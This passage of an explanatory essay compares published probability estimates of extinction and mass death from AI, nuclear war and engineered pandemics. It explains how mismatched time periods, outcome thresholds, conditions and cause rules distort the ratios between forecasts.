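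The AI estimate remains higher throughout that range, but only because it comes from the safety leaders. The XPT superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, nearly the same as the worked nuclear figure of 0.42%. The comparison therefore reflects differences between two groups of people as well as between two dangers. Using one group's answers for both dangers would avoid this.

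### Ratios within single sources

Taking a ratio from a single source also removes much of the effect of some people being more pessimistic than others, or more willing to give large numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and biological risks. Two people who disagree about the size of every risk can therefore still agree about the ratios.

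The table shows each source's AI figure divided by its figures for nuclear war and engineered pandemics. A number below one means AI is the less likely cause.

| Source and outcome | AI ÷ nuclear | AI ÷ engineered pandemics |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, existential catastrophe in 100 years | 100 | 3 |
| XPT superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | 5.1 | 38 |
| XPT domain experts, extinction by 2100 | 5.5 | 3 |
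| 2008 survey, extinction before 2100 | 5 | 2.5 |
| XPT superforecasters, over 10% dead | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| XPT domain experts, over 10% dead | 1.5 | 4 |
| 2008 survey, at least a billion dead | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2008 survey, at least a million dead | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Three of the four ratios of AI to nuclear extinction risk are close to five. That agreement is surprising, since the underlying AI estimates range from 0.38% to 5%. The domain experts' ratio is the least reliable of the three because AI specialists supplied the numerator and nuclear specialists the denominator. But the tournament also included specialists in existential risk generally, who estimated both risks. They put the risk at 4.75% for AI and, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, 0.7% for nuclear weapons, a ratio of nearly seven.

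Ord's ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk, at 100, is the exception. This may be partly because his outcome includes disempowerment. If three-quarters of his AI risk were disempowerment and all of his nuclear risk were extinction, his ratio for extinction would be 25, still five times the superforecasters'. His 2024 lecture suggests that he would now raise the nuclear figure, but doubling it would only halve the ratio. Hadshar writes that Ord and the superforecasters agree on how the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and natural causes compare, with each about ten times the next. This is roughly right for nuclear weapons and natural causes, but it understates Ord's ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk by a factor of ten.

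The engineered pandemic ratios for extinction are less stable. The superforecasters' ratio of 38 would fall to about four, in line with the others, if it were calculated from the estimate for pathogens they gave before the tournament. The domain experts' ratio is based on only seven biosecurity experts.

Ord and the superforecasters also rank nuclear war and engineered pandemics in opposite orders. Ord considers engineered pandemics 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were 7.4 times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction. Their estimates cover slightly different periods and outcomes, but these differences could not explain a reversal this large.

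Estimates that use the same definition may still not give a usable ratio. In a 2015 report for the Global Challenges Foundation, Pamlin and Armstrong estimated the chance that each danger would kill everyone or permanently destroy civilization within 100 years. Aird lists their figures as 0.005% for nuclear war and 0–10% for AI. The AI risk could be anywhere from zero to 2,000 times the nuclear risk, so these figures can't be used to rank the two.

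### Samotsvety's 2024 estimates

The forecasting group Samotsvety published another set of estimates in 2024. For each of a long list of dangers, seven of its members estimated the chance that it would directly kill more than a million people in at least one of the next ten years.

| Danger | Estimate |
|---|---|
| War | 23% |
| Natural pandemic | 22% |
| World war | 12% |
| AI | 10% |
| Biological weapons | 2.2% |

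These figures share an outcome and a period, but they can't give an exact AI-to-nuclear ratio for the table because the group didn't forecast nuclear war. It appears only in a list of questions that the forecasters might have answered if they had unlimited energy. Nearly any nuclear attack that killed a million people would be part of a war, so the nuclear figure should be no higher than the figure for war, about 23%. By these forecasts, AI is therefore at least 0.4 times as likely as nuclear war to kill a million people in a year. The ratio has no upper limit, because the forecasters may have thought that almost all such wars would be conventional.

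For biological weapons the ratio is about 4.5, but it isn't quite comparable with the other ratios. Samotsvety counted an event under every heading that fitted, so an AI-designed biological weapon used in a world war would count three times. Six forecasters answered the AI question, but only three answered the one on biological weapons. The AI answers ranged from 1% to 40%, which would put the ratio between about 0.5 and 18.

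The 40% shows how much the cause rule can matter. The forecaster who appears to have given it explained the calculation. There was a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years, a 70% chance of a million deaths if it came and a 20% chance if it didn't:

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 40%

The 70% estimate includes wars fought with AI weapons. In a comment on the same question, a forecaster was unsure whether wars caused by AI should count. If the members applied different rules, part of the fortyfold spread between their answers comes from those rules rather than from disagreement about the future.

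### Which mismatches matter most

The examples so far suggest an order of importance. The middle column gives the usual effect on a single figure.

| Mismatch | Usual size | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One year against a century | 60 to 100 times | 0.35% a year becomes 23% by 2100 |
| Mass death against extinction | 5 to 80 times | XPT superforecasters: 6 for AI, 54 for nuclear weapons, 80 for engineered pathogens |
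| Conditional against unconditional | 2 to 5 times | AGI by 2070 raises superforecasters' extinction estimate from 0.225% to 1% |
| One cause rule against another | up to about 2 times | Wars that AI starts move from the nuclear total to the AI total |
| "By 2100" against the next 100 years | up to 1.35 times | 20% becomes 26% |

The first adjustment is for the time period, because a difference in periods distorts comparisons of all small risks by about the same very large factor. It is also the easiest difference to correct, at least for dangers with a steady rate.

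Differences in how outcomes are defined can distort a comparison even more when one of the thresholds is low. The Metaculus forecasters gave an 11% chance that Russia would detonate a nuclear weapon in 2022, including in a test. They gave 2% for a detonation that killed someone outside Russia, and 0.35% for full-scale nuclear war. A news story could report any of the three as the risk of Russia "going nuclear". The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert in the 2026 LEAP survey gave a 62% chance that AI causes a disaster with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median for an AI disaster that kills a tenth of humanity by then was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. The largest relative gap is in the 2008 survey, for which Sandberg and Bostrom report medians of 60% for a natural pandemic that kills a million people and 0.05% for one that causes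 extinction.

Even when AI and nuclear estimates use the same outcome, their ratio depends on which outcome that is. The superforecasters' ratio of AI to nuclear risk is 0.5 for mass death and 5.1 for extinction. The choice of a shared time period matters much less for small, steady risks, because their ratio is nearly the same over a year as over a century. No outcome is neutral or gives the "real" ratio, so anyone who reports one should explain their choice of outcome.

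Conditions usually matter less, except when a figure covers only one step in a long chain of events. The 16% chance of Russian nuclear use in Samotsvety's 2022 forecast was 44 times the resulting chance of a strike on London. Policy assumptions have a smaller effect. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, adding safeguards cut the most likely catastrophic risk from 21.5% to 12%.

Some figures can't be converted without information that the original researchers didn't collect. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign policy institute, held three workshops on how a crisis between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China might escalate. Its *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) explains that participants estimated the chance of each step in the escalation over "the duration of the crisis or conflict", not a fixed period. Converting these estimates to yearly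 figures would require an estimate of how often such crises begin. The definition of nuclear use was also very broad, covering both a Russian test above the Kara Sea and an attack on Kyiv.

Copying mistakes can be as large as any of these distortions. James Fodor, a critic of *The Precipice*, estimated the existential risk from AI over the next century. Aird lists his estimate as 0.05%, and Hadshar lists it as 0.0005%. The fraction 0.0005 is the same as 0.05%, so someone may have added a percent sign without moving the decimal point. The figures quoted from Pamlin and Armstrong's report have a similar problem. Aird gives 0.0001% for synthetic biology, and Williams gives 0.01% for biological risk. These lists are useful, but it's worth checking the original sources before dividing one number by another.

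### Disagreement that no conversion removes

When two figures are defined in exactly the same way, any remaining gap is a disagreement about the world, and it can be enormous. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. Their estimates ranged from 0.000000005% to 0.02%, a factor of four million, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Carnegie's own workshops also produced very wide ranges, which it attributes mainly to deep disagreement about how wars escalate and less to forecasting as a method.

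For AI, conversion removes some gaps and leaves others. The safety leaders' 25% is more than five times the 4.75% that the XPT's existential risk specialists gave. Reduced to extinction with Greenblatt's guess, it is 6.3%, and most of the gap is gone. The superforecasters' 0.38% has the same outcome and deadline as the specialists' figure, and the specialists' is still more than 12 times as high. (The groups answered more than three years apart, so new evidence about AI could also have affected the comparison with the safety leaders.)

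Which danger shows the most disagreement depends on how one measures disagreement. The XPT's experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI in percentage points, but the ratio between their extinction estimates was largest for engineered pathogens, at about a hundred, compared with about eight for AI and seven for nuclear weapons. Individual answers varied far more than group medians. The 95th-percentile answer for the yearly rate of extinction was about 5,800 times the 5th-percentile answer for nuclear weapons and 489,000 times for AI.

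The tournament's experts and superforecasters have been about equally accurate so far, so their forecasting records have not settled who is right. More evidence may not settle the disagreement soon. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that learning the answer to one of the most informative short-term questions would be expected to narrow the 20-point gap between its AI sceptics and worried experts on existential catastrophe by only about one point.

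To explain the gap between two very different estimates, it helps to find a third that comes from the same group as one and uses the same outcome definition as the other. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.13% chance of causing mass death and a 0.38% chance of causing extinction, while AI experts gave 12% and 3%. The experts' 12% for mass death is about 32 times the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction. Comparing both with the superforecasters' 2.13% for mass death shows that about a factor of six comes from the different groups and a factor of five or six from the different outcomes, so neither explains the gap alone.

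### When AI comes first

AI ranks above nuclear war for extinction by 2100 in every source here that gives usable figures for both, with ratios from about 5 to 100 (Ord's figures are for existential catastrophe rather than extinction). It also ranks above engineered pandemics, with ratios from 2.5 to 38. These orderings hold under every conversion in this section because each comes from people who judged the dangers by the same definitions. The orderings can change when the compared figures come from different sources. For example, the superforecasters' AI figure ties with the converted Metaculus figure.

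AI no longer consistently ranks first when the comparison includes disasters that humanity would survive. Superforecasters and the 2008 respondents both thought nuclear war about twice as likely as AI to kill on the scale of a billion people, while the experts thought AI more likely. At that scale, AI ranks above engineered pandemics in the tournament but below them in the 2008 survey. The 2008 respondents and Samotsvety both thought AI much less likely than war in general to cause a million deaths.

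The order over the next few years depends on the timing of AI risk. Here are the tournament's AI figures divided by its nuclear ones for each deadline:

| By the end of | Superforecasters, extinction | Experts, extinction | Superforecasters, over 10% dead | Experts, over 10% dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| 2050 | 3 | 9 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 2100 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

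The superforecasters thought AI was a tenth as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction by 2030, and the experts thought the two equally likely. Assuming constant rates, the bottom row alone would imply that AI was five times as likely as nuclear war to do so.

Assuming a constant rate can also make AI look too safe. The safety leaders' median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. If all their risk comes with AGI, and AGI is nearly certain by 2100, half of their 25% risk falls by the end of 2033. That is 12.5%, compared with 3.1% at a constant rate. The chance of nuclear extinction over the same eight years is about 0.05% on the worked assumptions. The AI risk, which includes disempowerment, is then about 240 times as large with the transition model and 60 times as large with a constant rate. The superforecasters' forecasts imply less near-term AI risk than a constant rate does, while the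 safety leaders' dates imply more. Evidence on AI progress since 2022 has favoured earlier dates, so the tournament's figures for 2030 are probably more outdated than those for 2100.

Whether AI outweighs all other dangers combined depends on how fast AI progresses. In the LEAP survey, the experts' median estimate of the risk of mass death from AI this century is about twice as large as that for all other dangers combined if AI progress is rapid, and less than half as large if it is slow.

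### Wording for a comparable figure

A risk figure that other people can compare with their own fits in a sentence or two:

> In [month and year], [number and kind of people] gave a [median or mean] chance of X% that [danger, with the rule for shared causes] will cause [outcome, with its threshold] between [start] and [end], assuming [conditions].

If someone has converted the figure, the original should stay beside the result, together with the assumption that links them. The nuclear forecast from the worked example would read:

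In March 2022, 13 Metaculus forecasters gave a median 0.35% chance that the United States and Russia would fight a nuclear war by the end of that year, with each side launching at least 100 warheads. If the annual risk stays between 0.1% and 0.45% from 2027, the chance of such a war by the end of 2100 is between 7% and 28.5%.
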